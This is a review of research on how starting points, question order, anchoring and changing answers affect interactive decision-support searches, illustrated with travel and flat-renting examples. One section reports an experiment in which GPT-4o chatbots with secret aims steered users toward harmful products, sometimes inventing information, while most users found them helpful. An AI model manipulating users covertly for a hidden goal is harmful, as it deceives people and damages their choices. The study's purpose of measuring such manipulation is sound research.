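People may also change their answers because they get bored, and an experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, may have detected this. Bandit algorithms recommend items by trying different kinds and favouring those people rate highly. The standard versions assume that a person's taste stays fixed, and the experiment was designed to test that assumption.

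People recruited online read 50 short comics, ten from each of five series, and rated each comic from 1 to 9. The session took less than half an hour. One group of 40 people read the series in rotation, and another group of 38 read all ten comics from one series before moving on to the next. Both groups read the same comics, so their average ratings should have been about the same if enjoyment did not depend on what people had just read.

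The table gives the average rating in rotation minus the average rating in blocks, so a positive number means people liked the comics better when the series alternated.

| Series | Everyone | Daily comics readers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | +0.29 | −0.39 | +0.78 |
| Gag | +0.13 | −0.56 | +0.64 |
| Office | +0.05 | −0.65 | +0.55 |
| Political, conservative | +0.45 | −0.69 | +1.27 |
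| Political, liberal | +0.57 | −0.66 | +1.48 |

For the whole sample, Liu and colleagues report a significant difference in three of the five series, the family comics and both political ones. They used a 10% threshold with a correction for testing five series. At the more usual 5%, the difference for the family comics would not be significant. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the ratings as independent even though each person gave ten per series.

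Among people who did not read comics every day, the gap between the two orders generally widened as the session went on. Boredom would produce this pattern, although the researchers did not test for it directly and mention other possible causes, such as a wish for variety. The daily readers' ratings are harder to explain, because they rated the blocks higher in every series and the gap stayed about the same throughout. With only 17 daily readers in one group and 16 in the other, one group may simply have contained more generous raters.

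Each person read the comics in only one order, so the experiment compares groups and can't show that any one person's answers changed. Even if boredom is the right explanation, people's tastes may not have changed. Someone tired of political cartoons after ten in a row may enjoy them again tomorrow. The same problem could arise late in a search, when the system shows one similar plan after another. If the traveller starts rejecting trips like B, they may be tired of looking at them but still want to go on one.

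## Do the starting point, the order of steps and the system's suggestions change the choice?

All three can change the choice. In experiments with real people, the first solution on the screen affected where some searches ended, and the order of the questions affected which option people chose. People also changed their ratings of options after talking to a chatbot with a hidden aim, and most of them still found the chatbot helpful. None of these experiments tested an AI system that searches for plans, so they show what could go wrong in such a search but not how often it does.

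### The first solution on the screen

The most direct evidence comes from *The effects of anchoring in interactive MCDM solution methods* (Buchanan and Corner, 1997). Buchanan and Corner tested whether the starting point affected the final solution, and compared two interactive methods for multiple-criteria decision making (MCDM). Participants worked on a problem with three objectives and a continuous range of solutions, so they had no list to choose from.

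Stanley Zionts and Jyrki Wallenius published one of them in 1976. The program starts with a set of weights and shows the best solution for those weights. It then offers trades away from that solution, such as four more points of comfort for three fewer points of cheapness. The person accepts each trade, refuses it or says they can't decide. Every clear answer rules out some weights. The program then picks new weights that fit all the answers so far, shows the best solution for them and offers more trades. It stops when the person refuses all the trades it offers.

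The other method was free search. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) describes it as having no prescribed starting point and letting people explore the possible solutions however they like.

The starting point anchored people who used the Zionts-Wallenius method, but its effect in free search was not statistically significant. Buchanan and Corner hypothesize that a method's structure determines how strongly the starting point matters. However, the effect could be about the same size in both methods even though it was significant in only one.

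The three trips from the first section show how the starting point could change the choice. Suppose the traveller cares equally about cheapness and comfort, so trip B is the best for them, but they count every lost point double. If the search starts at trip A, the program offers to swap it for B, which would gain four points of comfort and lose three of cheapness. The three lost points count as six, so the traveller refuses. The program takes the refusal to mean that A has the higher weighted sum, which requires a weight on cheapness above 4/7, and so it rules out the traveller's real weight of 0.5.

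If the search starts at C instead, the traveller is offered B, which has three more points of cheapness and two fewer of comfort. They refuse again, and the program limits the weight on cheapness to below 0.4. The same person ends up with A or C depending on where they started, and either way the program has discarded B, the best trip. In free search they might also turn B down at first, but they could return to it later because a refusal doesn't rule anything out.

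### Even Swaps and the order of questions

Even Swaps is a method for choosing between a few options that differ in several ways. John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described it in their 1999 book *Smart Choices*. The person choosing makes the options equal on one attribute after another until the choice is obvious.

1. Remove any option that isn't Pareto-optimal.
2. Take one attribute and change an option's value so that it matches another option.
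3. Decide what change in a different attribute would exactly cancel out the first change. This is the even swap, and the altered option should be just as good as the original.
4. Ignore the attribute on which the options no longer differ.
5. Repeat until one option is clearly the best.

Suppose someone is choosing between two flats of the same size. The near flat costs €880 a month and is 20 minutes from work. The far flat costs €700 and is 50 minutes away. The person imagines that the far flat is also 20 minutes away and decides how much extra rent would cancel out that improvement. If they say €210, they can treat the far flat as costing €910 with a 20-minute commute. The commutes are then the same, so they choose the near flat because its rent is lower.

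They could have started by changing the near flat's commute or by making the rents equal. In theory the result would be the same, but Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, found in an experiment that different orders of swaps systematically led people to different choices. The researchers explain this by two biases that add up over successive swaps. The first is scale compatibility, which leads people to give too much weight to the attribute in which they state their answer, called the measuring stick. The second is loss aversion, which leads them to give too much weight to whichever attribute gets worse.

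Suppose a minute of commuting is really worth €7 to the person, and each bias adds 20% to the weight of the attribute it affects.

| Question | Answer without bias | Answer with both biases | Flat chosen with both biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The far flat gets 30 minutes closer. How much more rent would cancel that out? | €210 | €146 | Far flat, at €846 against €880 |
| The near flat gets 30 minutes further away. How much less rent would make up for it? | €210 | €210 | Near flat, at €670 against €700 |

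Both questions use rent as the measure. In the first, rent is also the attribute that gets worse, so both biases make a rent increase seem bigger than it is, and a smaller increase seems to be enough. In the second, the commute gets worse, so the biases work against each other. The person's tastes are the same in both rows, and the near flat is really worth €30 a month more to them.

Lahtinen and Hämäläinen propose choosing an order in which the biases cancel out, rather than trying to remove the bias from every answer. Their conference talk *Path Dependence in Operational Research* (2016) gives an example with three equally important attributes, where the measuring-stick bias doubles the weight of one attribute in each comparison. If the person compares the first attribute with the second and the second with the third, the resulting weights are 4, 2 and 1. Comparing the third attribute with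 the first adds the same error in the other direction, so combining all three answers gives the correct, equal weights.

This example also shows that looking for contradictions can be a misleading test of stability. The two answers that produce weights of 4, 2 and 1 are consistent with each other but wrong. The three answers that produce the right weights are circular, because each attribute appears twice as important as the next one around the circle, so a program that rejected circular answers would throw away the better set.

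According to the talk, this approach works only if researchers understand the bias well. For instance, if the measuring-stick effect were strong and loss aversion weak, the second question about the flats would no longer give the right answer.

In *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin tested several remedies on simulated decision makers with both biases, some of whom also made random errors. One remedy is to state every swap in terms of something on which the options start out equal. If all the flats were 60 minutes from work, for example, people could trade rent and size for minutes. The measuring-stick bias would then shrink every difference by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. Another remedy is to compare the real options with an imaginary one that has middling values, so that no real option sets the standard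 for gains and losses.

Standard Even Swaps gave the same result as a process without bias in 86% of cases. The remedies raised that to 92–98%, but the best one needed about twice as many swaps. These figures depend on the biases the researchers built into the simulation. They also leave out fatigue, which could matter when a real person must answer twice as many questions.

### How much a suggested number matters

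Sun and colleagues surveyed 320 people from six European countries to measure the effect of a starting value. The participants imagined renting a flat and judged two attributes, the monthly rent (€700 to €1,500) and the distance to work (5 to 20 km). The researchers wanted to work out each person's value function for each attribute.

In this method, midvalue splitting, the person first looks for the halfway point in value. For rent, this is the amount where a drop from €1,500 is worth as much to them as a further drop to €700. For someone who mainly wants to avoid very high rents, it might be €1,200. The person then splits each half in the same way, and a curve through the points shows how much they value each rent.

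An analyst normally suggests a first amount, which can anchor people's answers. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned people to see two low amounts, two high amounts, one of each in either order, or none. Everyone then gave their own halfway point. In the table, 0 is the lowest rent or distance and 1 is the highest.

| Rents suggested | Halfway point for rent | Halfway point for distance |
|---|---|---|
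| €860, then €1,020 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| €860, then €1,340 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| €1,340, then €860 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| €1,340, then €1,180 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

People who saw high amounts gave higher answers than people who saw low ones. Over the full ranges, the gap comes to about €56 of rent and 0.75 km of distance.

Sun and colleagues conclude that leaving out the suggestion and pairing a high one with a low one each reduced the bias. For rent, the answers did fall between the two extremes. The evidence for distance is weaker, because the groups that saw one high and one low value gave about the same answers as the group that saw only low values, and the overall difference between the five groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

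People who saw no suggestion gave almost the same answers as those who saw low ones. One reason may be that the last low suggestion, €1,020 (0.40 on the scale), was close to what people answered without help, while the last high suggestion was 0.60. The experiment therefore shows mainly that a suggestion well above people's usual answers raises those answers. It can't show whether an equally distant low suggestion would lower them by as much.

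Small shifts of this kind can change a recommendation. Before the main questions, each person adjusted the details of three imaginary flats until they liked all three equally. The scoring always gave two of the flats exactly 0.5, so the third should have scored 0.5 as well. Instead, it scored higher for 82% of the people who saw high suggestions and 51% of those who saw low ones. A program that relied on these scores would have recommended the third flat to everyone for whom it scored above 0.5, even though they had no favourite. But it also scored above 0.5 for 63% of the people who saw no suggestion, so anchoring can't be the only source of error.

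Many people also found the task hard. Sun and colleagues excluded 84 of the 404 people who finished the questionnaire because those 84 gave values outside the range or the same value for every point. Nobody in the survey chose a flat, so we don't know how many choices the anchors would have changed.

Midvalue splitting includes a consistency check, but anchored answers can pass it. If a high suggestion moves the halfway point and the later points move with it, the answers still fit together. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish between consistency within one set of answers and consistency between sets that begin with different suggestions, because only a comparison between sets can reveal an anchor.

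In *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, Rezaei (2020) also found anchoring when university students used two similar methods, SMART and Swing. Both methods ask people to score attributes against a fixed starting score. The effect of anchoring depended on the method, which fits Buchanan and Corner's hypothesis about structure.

Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson suggest that anchoring occurs because an anchor makes people think of what an option has in common with it and overlook the differences. They tested this explanation in five experiments. If it is right, a traveller who starts with trip A will notice how B resembles A and may undervalue B's main advantage, its extra comfort.

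### Early habits in chat logs

How people word their requests to a chatbot also seems to depend on how they started. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed tasks and wording separately in about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 people who used ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024. Regular users kept bringing new kinds of task, roughly two for every three conversations, but after about five conversations they had settled on two to four ways of wording their requests.

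People were much more likely to use a word later if they had used it in their first five conversations. Those who said "please" early used it in 29% of their later conversations, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 words and phrases, people who used one early were 5.7 to 49.4 times as likely as others to use it later.

Much of this could reflect differences between people, because a polite person says "please" both early and late. Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model, but each user either did or didn't use a given word early on, so the model can't compare the same person with and without the early habit. They acknowledge that their data can't establish causation.

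The study concerns how people use an assistant, not how much they value different outcomes. Someone who always types short commands may want something different every time. A fixed habit could still affect a search if the person never mentions certain conditions as a result. Habits can also change, as when users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to experiment with their wording again.

### Chatbots with hidden aims

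A starting value can influence people even if nobody intends it to. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot is instructed to influence people. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first had instructions to act in the user's interest. The second had secret instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. It would receive 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same secret aim and a list of psychological tactics.

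Each person worked through three situations, which involved either purchases or emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. In one, they read a request for a fitness tracker within a budget and gave each of four unnamed products a score out of ten. The researchers had designed one product to suit the request. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that didn't exist, an overpriced one with unnecessary features, and a low-priced one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. After at least ten turns of conversation with the chatbot, people rated the products again.

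| | Neutral chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: shifted to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: shifted to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, but the effect sizes are consistent with the figures here.) The harmful shifts include moves from one harmful option to another, so some of these people had not started with the best option.

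A hidden aim was enough for the chatbot to shift people's choices, and adding the list of tactics made little difference to how often they shifted. Most people didn't seem to mind the influence or notice it. Between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative chatbot found it helpful. In the purchase situations, 13% of people whose chatbot had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose chatbot also had the list of tactics. The researchers hadn't asked about this directly, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

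People also shifted towards harmful options after talking to the neutral chatbot. Sabour and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have had biases of its own. Some of these shifts could also be response noise, since nobody rated the options twice without a conversation in between. The difference between the chatbots is therefore more informative than the total shifts with each one. For purchases, the hidden aim raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 33 percentage points.

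The experiment doesn't show how many people changed what they valued, because they were judging products for an imaginary user with no money at stake. The chatbot with tactics also sometimes invented information, and someone who believes a false claim about a fitness tracker can rate it higher without changing what they want in one. The result would be just as bad for the user, because a search program would treat the new rating as a preference and look for similar products.

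### Learning or steering?

A traveller who starts out wanting the cheapest trip and ends up paying for comfort may have learned something, or the program may have steered them. In both cases, the final choice can depend on the path taken to reach it. Hämäläinen and Lahtinen (2016), in *Path dependence in Operational Research*, identify seven sources of path dependence, including learning. So if a different order of steps would have led to a different choice, that alone does not mean anything went wrong.

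Sabour and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which uses arguments openly, from manipulation, which is covert and serves a hidden aim. That distinction works well for their chatbots, but it doesn't cover a program that steers people by accident. It is more useful to ask whether the person would endorse the change in their preference if they knew how it came about, and whether another fair order of options would have produced it.

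Some cases are easy to judge. A traveller who lowers their targets after learning that no trip scores 9 on both counts will be happy with that explanation, and would have learned this whatever the order of the steps. A renter whose answer went up because a researcher happened to mention €1,340 would probably want to reconsider, and the other groups in the survey show that the increase depended on the number mentioned. The ParetoChat user who never heard about the 30-minute delivery plan is an in-between case, because they would probably have found the plan too expensive but should have been told it existed.

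Telling people how they were influenced takes fairly little effort, and Sabour and colleagues did so at the end of their experiment, but they analysed only the ratings from before and after the conversation. A third rating, after the explanation, would have shown how many people still held their new preference once they knew about the hidden aim.

People's endorsement isn't always reliable. As the previous section described, people tend to think more highly of an option's features once they have chosen it, so they may defend a choice whatever led to it. They also can't tell from introspection how much an anchor affected them. Some might reject a sensible change because they resent the attempt to influence them. Explaining the influence before the final choice would help, because people can still easily change their minds then.

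Trying another order is more objective. In 1990, Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius suggested using several starting points in interactive optimisation, as Lahtinen and colleagues note. But a person who repeats a search remembers the first one, and response noise alone can change the result. A company with many users could avoid both problems by giving each user a random starting point and comparing the groups, as Sun and colleagues did. This would show the average effect of the starting point, but not whether it affected a particular person.

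If two orders of steps lead to different choices, the difference can still come from learning. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen point out in their talk that what people learn can depend on the path, even when two paths start and end in the same place. One traveller might see an overnight coach early on and realise how much they value sleep, while another never sees it. The first traveller's new preference depends on the order, but that traveller would endorse it. Getting the same result in every order also doesn't rule out steering. If a booking site always leaves out a rival's trip, changing the order of the remaining trips won't reveal the omission.

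One might object that every search steers people to some extent, because something has to come first. Even without a suggested number, people may use an anchor of their own, such as the rent they pay now. And if people construct their preferences as they answer, there is no original preference to compare the new one with. On this view, learning differs from steering only in whether we approve of the result.

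But the comparison only needs several reasonable orders that nobody picked for their effect on the outcome, such as random ones. If they all lead to the same choice, it doesn't matter that none of them is neutral. If they don't, the size of the difference shows how much the order matters. Random orders also push different people in different directions, whereas a chatbot that gets points for selling the wrong product pushes everyone in the same direction and can adapt its approach to each person.

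This reply doesn't settle every case. Two fair orders of steps might leave the same person with different preferences, and they might endorse either one even knowing fully how it arose. Neither would then better reflect what they really want. The program could still show them the best plan from each order and explain why the two differ, so that their choice isn't determined by the order they happened to follow.

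## When does a change of preference alter the final result?

Many changes of preference don't alter the final choice. A change matters if it makes another option better, and the harm depends on how much better that option is and whether the search can still reach it. Most of the evidence comes from calculations and simulated users. In the most relevant experiment with real people, participants reported the height of a curve rather than what they wanted.

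### Switching points

A switching point is a weight at which one option overtakes another. For the three trips, B scores higher than C when the weight on cheapness, *w*, is above 0.40, and higher than A when *w* is below 4/7 (about 0.57). Trip B therefore ranks first when *w* is between those two values.

| Weight on cheapness | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Lost by ending with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
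| 0.45 | 5.70 | 6.55 | 6.30 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 6.30 | 6.45 | 5.70 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 6.60 | 6.40 | 5.40 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 7.80 | 6.20 | 4.20 | 1.6 |

A traveller whose weight on price rises from 0.45 to 0.55 cares noticeably more about price but still wants trip B. A rise half that size, from 0.55 to 0.60, makes trip A the best choice.

People's stated weights can easily move this far. When Ebrahimi and colleagues had people divide the credit for a research paper among its sections twice, about an eighth of the total moved between sections. If an eighth of the traveller's total weight moved from comfort to cheapness, *w* would rise from 0.45 to 0.575, just past the switching point. Trip A would then be better by only 0.025 points, so the traveller would lose very little by keeping B.

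The gap is always small just past a switching point, because the two options are worth the same at that point. When *w* is above 4/7, the traveller who stays with B loses 7*w* − 4 points. If the values in the table are also the values in the Bradley-Terry formula, a traveller with a weight of 0.60 would choose A over B only 55% of the time, rising to 83% at a weight of 0.80.

Most real problems have many more than three options, so the switching points are closer together and the best choice changes more often. But when many options are similar, keeping the old choice after a small change in preference loses very little. Suppose there are thousands of trips, and their scores form a smooth quarter-circle from 10 for cheapness and 0 for comfort to 0 for cheapness and 10 for comfort. Almost any change in weight changes which trip is best. Yet a traveller who chose at equal weights and kept that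 trip would lose only 0.035 points if their weight on cheapness moved to 0.55, 0.14 at 0.60 and 0.54 at 0.70, so doubling the move roughly quadruples the loss.

### Options the search has thrown away

So far the traveller could always switch to A. Many programs save time by pruning, which means discarding options that earlier answers seem to rule out. Suppose the traveller has a weight of 0.45 and says they prefer B to A, so the program drops A. If their weight later rises, they still end up with B, losing 0.2 points at a weight of 0.60 and 1.6 points at 0.80. Nothing prompts the program to ask about A again, so the traveller may never find out that A would have been better.

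A change of preference alters the final choice only if it makes a different option the best one and that option is still available. Whether the person should care depends on how much better that option is. If it is no longer available, the choice stays the same and the person loses the full difference in value between that option and the one chosen.

A program can also discard options the person has never seen. Nasrabadi, Dehnokhalaji and colleagues (2019), in *Using convex preference cones in multiple criteria decision making and related fields*, review methods that do this, starting with one that Korhonen, Wallenius and Zionts published in 1984. The methods assume that more of any criterion is better and that a blend of two options is never worse than the worse of the two. (The technical name for the second assumption is quasi-concavity.)

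For example, suppose the options also include an overnight coach that scores 10 for cheapness and 1 for comfort. Going from B to A gains three points of cheapness and loses four of comfort. One more point of cheapness at the same rate would give a hypothetical option that scores 10 for cheapness and 1.67 for comfort, slightly better than the coach. A is a blend of B and this hypothetical option, and a blend can't be worse than both its parts. So if the traveller prefers B to A, A must be at least as good as the hypothetical option, and the program can discard the coach without showing it.

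The logic is sound as long as the answer was right and the preference lasts. But if the traveller's weight later rises to 0.80, the coach is worth 8.2 points and B only 6.2. The traveller then loses 2 points because they were never offered the coach.

A slip can do similar harm. If a traveller says they prefer A to B, the program uses the same reasoning to rule out C, which lies beyond B in the other direction. If the only trips are A, B and C, that answer ends the search. The traveller with equal weights, who picks B over A 62% of the time, would end up with A the other 38% of the time and lose half a point. The order of the steps matters here because of what the program does with an answer, even if it doesn't affect the person's judgment as it did for the people in the previous section.

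Programs eliminate options early because people have limited patience for questions. Nasrabadi and colleagues report tests in which a version of the method needed about 20 comparisons to find the best of 100 or 150 options with four criteria, eliminating an average of five to eight options per question. A 2017 version chooses which pair to ask about partly by how many options it expects the answer to eliminate. This saves questions, but it also makes the program rely most heavily on the answers that would do the most damage if wrong.

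Letting people keep options they like is a simple safeguard. In ParetoChat, Ceyhan lets the user save solutions and return to earlier ones. *Using Shortlists to Support Decision Making and Improve Recommender System Performance* (2015) tested a similar feature with 60 real people, who used a recommendation system with and without a shortlist. Forty-seven said they were more satisfied with their choices when they had the shortlist, and three said they were more satisfied without it. People made their final choice from the shortlist in 215 of the 240 sessions that offered one.

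Those figures show that people like a shortlist and use it, but not that it led them to better choices. A shortlist also protects only the options a person has seen and thought worth saving, so it would not have protected the coach.

### Simulated searches with inconsistent answers

In *Impact of Number of Interactions, Different Interaction Patterns, and Human Inconsistencies*, Marquis, Gel and colleagues (2015) tested how much wrong answers harm a search that uses this kind of reasoning. No real people took part. The researchers used an algorithm the same team had introduced in *Interactive evolutionary multi-objective optimization for quasi-concave preference functions* (Fowler, Gel and colleagues, 2010).

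The program is a genetic algorithm, so it keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines the better ones to produce new ones. From time to time it shows the decision maker a small sample (six solutions in the 2015 simulations), and the decision maker picks the best and the worst. These two picks settle nine of the 15 possible pairwise comparisons, because the best beats the other five and the worst also loses to the remaining four. The program uses these comparisons to rank the rest of the population, including solutions the decision maker hasn't seen, then keeps and combines those near the top.

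Marquis and colleagues varied three things:

- how many times the program consulted the simulated user
- whether the questions came mostly early, in the middle, late, or at both ends of the search
- how inconsistent the answers were

They ran the algorithm on three kinds of problem: knapsack problems, which involve choosing what to pack when space is limited and each item is valuable in several ways, scheduling jobs, and deciding where to put facilities. Some simulated users had linear preferences, which are weighted sums like the traveller's. Others had Chebyshev preferences, which judge a solution by its worst weighted shortfall, much like the rule for targets in the first section.

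The algorithm found very good or even nearly optimal solutions after a reasonable number of questions. Minor inconsistencies did little harm. The timing of the questions also mattered little, which suggests that the first few answers do not determine everything.

Theory didn't guarantee this result, because Fowler and colleagues prove that the program ranks solutions correctly only if the answers fit the type of value function it assumes. The program probably tolerates errors because it uses answers to rank solutions rather than to rule them out. A good solution that drops out of the population can reappear when the program combines others, whereas the three-trip search could not bring B back.

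But the simulations don't show what happens when the errors all come early. A search may work despite scattered mistakes, and may do equally well with early or late questions, yet still fail if its first few answers are all wrong. A real change of preference also differs from random mistakes, which point in different directions and partly cancel out. After a lasting change, every new answer conflicts with the old ones in the same way.

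Linear and Chebyshev preferences are also fairly simple. In *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Algorithms*, Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2021) warn that leading algorithms struggle with more realistic preferences, so the same algorithm might tolerate fewer errors from a real person.

### A change in the third of nine rounds

Another set of simulations did include a lasting change in preferences. In *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024) had a simulated user rank five solutions in each of nine rounds of interaction with a genetic algorithm. The problems had 4, 10 or 20 objectives, but at first the user cared about only two. In the third round, the researchers shifted importance from those two to objectives the user had previously ignored, testing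 five strengths of change from none to a complete swap.

The table gives the average score of the best solution (higher is better) when the program worked on a fixed number of objectives. Some versions of the program could change which objectives these were. The first three names are standard mathematical test problems, and NK landscapes are artificial problems whose difficulty researchers can adjust.

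| Problem | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.985 |
| DTLZ2 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| DTLZ7 | 0.977 | 0.878 | 0.907 |
| NK landscapes | 0.729 | 0.780 | 0.819 |

Changes of the same strength hardly affected the score on the first two problems. On DTLZ7 they lowered it by a tenth, and the score had regained less than a third of that loss by the end. The good solutions to DTLZ7 lie in separate regions, so a population that has gathered in one may not easily reach another, even though the program hasn't formally ruled anything out. Shavarani and colleagues cite a similar observation by Taylor and colleagues, that a drastic change of preference can leave a search stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

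When the program started with all the objectives and could drop those that seemed irrelevant to the user, it finished at 0.948 on DTLZ7. This suggests that the versions with a fixed number of objectives had missed better solutions.

These averages combine all five strengths of change, including no change at all, so they understate the effect of a complete swap. The scores before and after the change also come from different value functions, so the score on the NK landscapes may have gone up because the new preferences were easier to satisfy. The program also had six more rounds to recover after the change. The researchers didn't test a change in round eight, which would have left only one.

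### Answers that steer the program

In all these simulations, the user reports its true preference, apart from some mistakes. Real people sometimes give an answer they know is inaccurate because they expect it to steer the program in a useful direction. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, tested whether this works.

In the study, 21 participants helped a program find the highest point of a curve that was visible to them but not to the program. In each round, the program prompted the participant for the curve's height at one position, and the participant could enter any height. To choose the next position, the program added its estimate of the height at each position to a measure of that estimate's uncertainty, so it favoured positions where either was high. The screen showed the participant both the estimate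 and the uncertainty.

Suppose the program has already found a low peak on the right and now asks the participant about a point on the left, on the lower slope of the highest peak. A truthful answer would send the program back to the right. If the participant exaggerates the point's height, the program explores further on the left and may find the highest peak.

Each participant did ten searches of ten rounds, then 20 searches of five rounds. The score, from 0 to 100, was the true height of the best position the program had asked about so far. Participants therefore couldn't raise it just by claiming a greater height. For comparison, the researchers ran the same program on the same curves with truthful answers.

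Searches with human answers scored higher than searches with a program's truthful answers (p < 0.001), and their scores rose faster (p = 0.031). The average distortion was 19.7 on a scale from 0 (a truthful answer) to 100 (the largest distortion the screen allowed). Moderate distortion appeared to work best. Only two participants did worse than the truthful program. One said they had not understood the task, and the other had given random answers in some searches to see what would happen.

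Many answers were probably fairly accurate, although Colella and colleagues say that most were far from the true height. The standard deviation was 26.1 and the distribution was heavily skewed towards large values, which suggests that a minority of big exaggerations raised the average.

It is also unclear how much expertise people need to steer well. The nine participants who knew the program's statistical method well did not score significantly higher overall than the other twelve, though they may have needed fewer rounds. Seeing the program's estimate and uncertainty seems to have mattered more. In a small pilot without that display, participants were much less able to steer the program. Eighteen of the 21 participants had a background in computer science, technology or engineering, so other people might find steering harder even with the display.

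The participants also knew where the highest point was, whereas someone searching for a trip doesn't know which one they will like best. But people can guide a search without knowing exactly which result they want. Colella and colleagues give the example of a viewer who clicks "like" on a *Hobbit* film they don't much care for because they want more fantasy films in the style of Tolkien.

If the program takes such an answer literally, it may infer a preference the person never had. Suppose the traveller with equal weights keeps seeing trips like A and, just to get something different, demands a comfort score of at least 8. When the program offers C, the traveller asks for something a little cheaper. Anyone reading the log would see the traveller drop a firm demand within one round, although they would have been happiest with B throughout.

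Whether exaggerating helps the traveller depends on how the program treats the demand. If the program treats it as a rough direction, it can move back to B in the next round. If the program treats it as a strict condition, it removes both A and B, and the traveller is left with C and half a point less value. People used to the first kind of program could easily get a bad result from the second.

### Does the chance to revise lead to better choices?

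The most direct test would let a random half of the participants revise their preferences during a search, hold the other half to their first answers, and compare the two groups' choices and how they later feel about them. A brief literature search found no experiment with real people that did this, or that randomly varied when participants could revise.

Several studies come close to answering this question. In *Looks Can Be Deceiving* (2023), people went through eight rounds of recommendations. In each round, they picked items they might watch that evening and rated two recommendation systems, and they could then change how much weight the systems gave to different goals. Everyone had this option, so we can't tell from the study what difference it made. Ou and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were after an interactive search, but they varied only the form of the feedback.

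*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) describes an experiment with 63 students who were looking for housing in the winter of 2004–2005. Each student used one of two versions of a website. Both versions let students revise their preferences, and one also suggested extra flats.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences stated at the start | 2.39 | 2.23 |
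| Preferences stated at the end | 3.04 | 3.69 |
| Rounds of revision | 2.89 | 3.00 |

Students who saw suggestions added about 1.5 preferences on average, compared with 0.7 for the others, in almost the same number of rounds. So what people see can affect how much they tell the program. But an extra preference only helps if the person really holds it, and the online experiment couldn't measure whether the students chose better flats.

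Chen, Xin and colleagues (2017) point out in *A virtual-decision-maker library considering personalities and dynamically changing preference structures* that people's subjectivity and fatigue make experiments with real users hard to design. They propose a collection of simulated decision makers with different characteristics. But we can't learn from simulated users whether real people are better off after revising their preferences.

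An experiment would also need to separate the benefit of revising preferences from the benefit of seeing more options, because people who revise usually see more options too. One solution would be to pair each person who can revise with someone who sees the same trips in the same order but can't influence the search. Both could then choose from the full list. If they were equally happy with their choices a month later, seeing the trips would probably have been enough. The researchers could also compare each person's final choice with the trip the program would have recommended from the first answers alone, and ask how much they would mind getting that trip instead.

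## How should a search algorithm treat inconsistent or changing answers?

The right treatment depends on why the answers differ. Averaging them reduces noise but slows the search's response to a real change in preference. A program usually can't tell noise from change from only two answers, so it needs a rule that works reasonably well in both cases. Almost all the evidence on such rules comes from simulated users. In a few studies, researchers used real people's ratings or opinions but simulated the changes in them.

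### Four rules for two answers

Suppose the traveller first gives cheapness a weight of 0.45 and later 0.65. Trip B is best for weights between 0.40 and about 0.57, and trip A is best above that.

| Rule | Weight the program uses | Trip |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both answers as strict conditions | None fits both | None |
| Average them | 0.55 | B |
| Count the latest twice | 0.58 | A, narrowly |
| Use only the latest | 0.65 | A |

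An algorithm that treats answers as strict conditions fails as soon as two answers conflict. The same happens with comparisons, because no weight fits both "B rather than A" and "A rather than B". In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) left three families of methods out of their experiments partly because those methods cannot handle noise or inconsistencies. One of the three dates from 2026, so recent methods can have this problem too.

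Strict conditions still suit some statements. If the traveller first rules out night trains and later accepts them, there is no sensible middle position, so the program should ask whether the new statement replaces the old one.

For weights, the cost of each rule depends on what the traveller really wants now:

| What happened | Lost by averaging (trip B) | Lost by using the latest (trip A) |
|---|---|---|
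| The weight was 0.45 all along and the second answer was a slip | 0 | 0.85 |
| The weight was 0.55 all along and both answers were slightly off | 0 | 0.15 |
| The weight really changed from 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.55 | 0 |

If the only possibilities are a slip and a real change, switching to A is the better choice when the chance of a real change is above 61%. If the alternative to a real change is a steady weight of 0.55, the threshold is 21%.

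A gap between two answers is weak evidence by itself that a traveller's preference has changed. If the weight a traveller gives to something is fixed, and their answers scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, two answers will differ by at least 0.2 about 16% of the time. Asking once more would help show whether the preference has changed.

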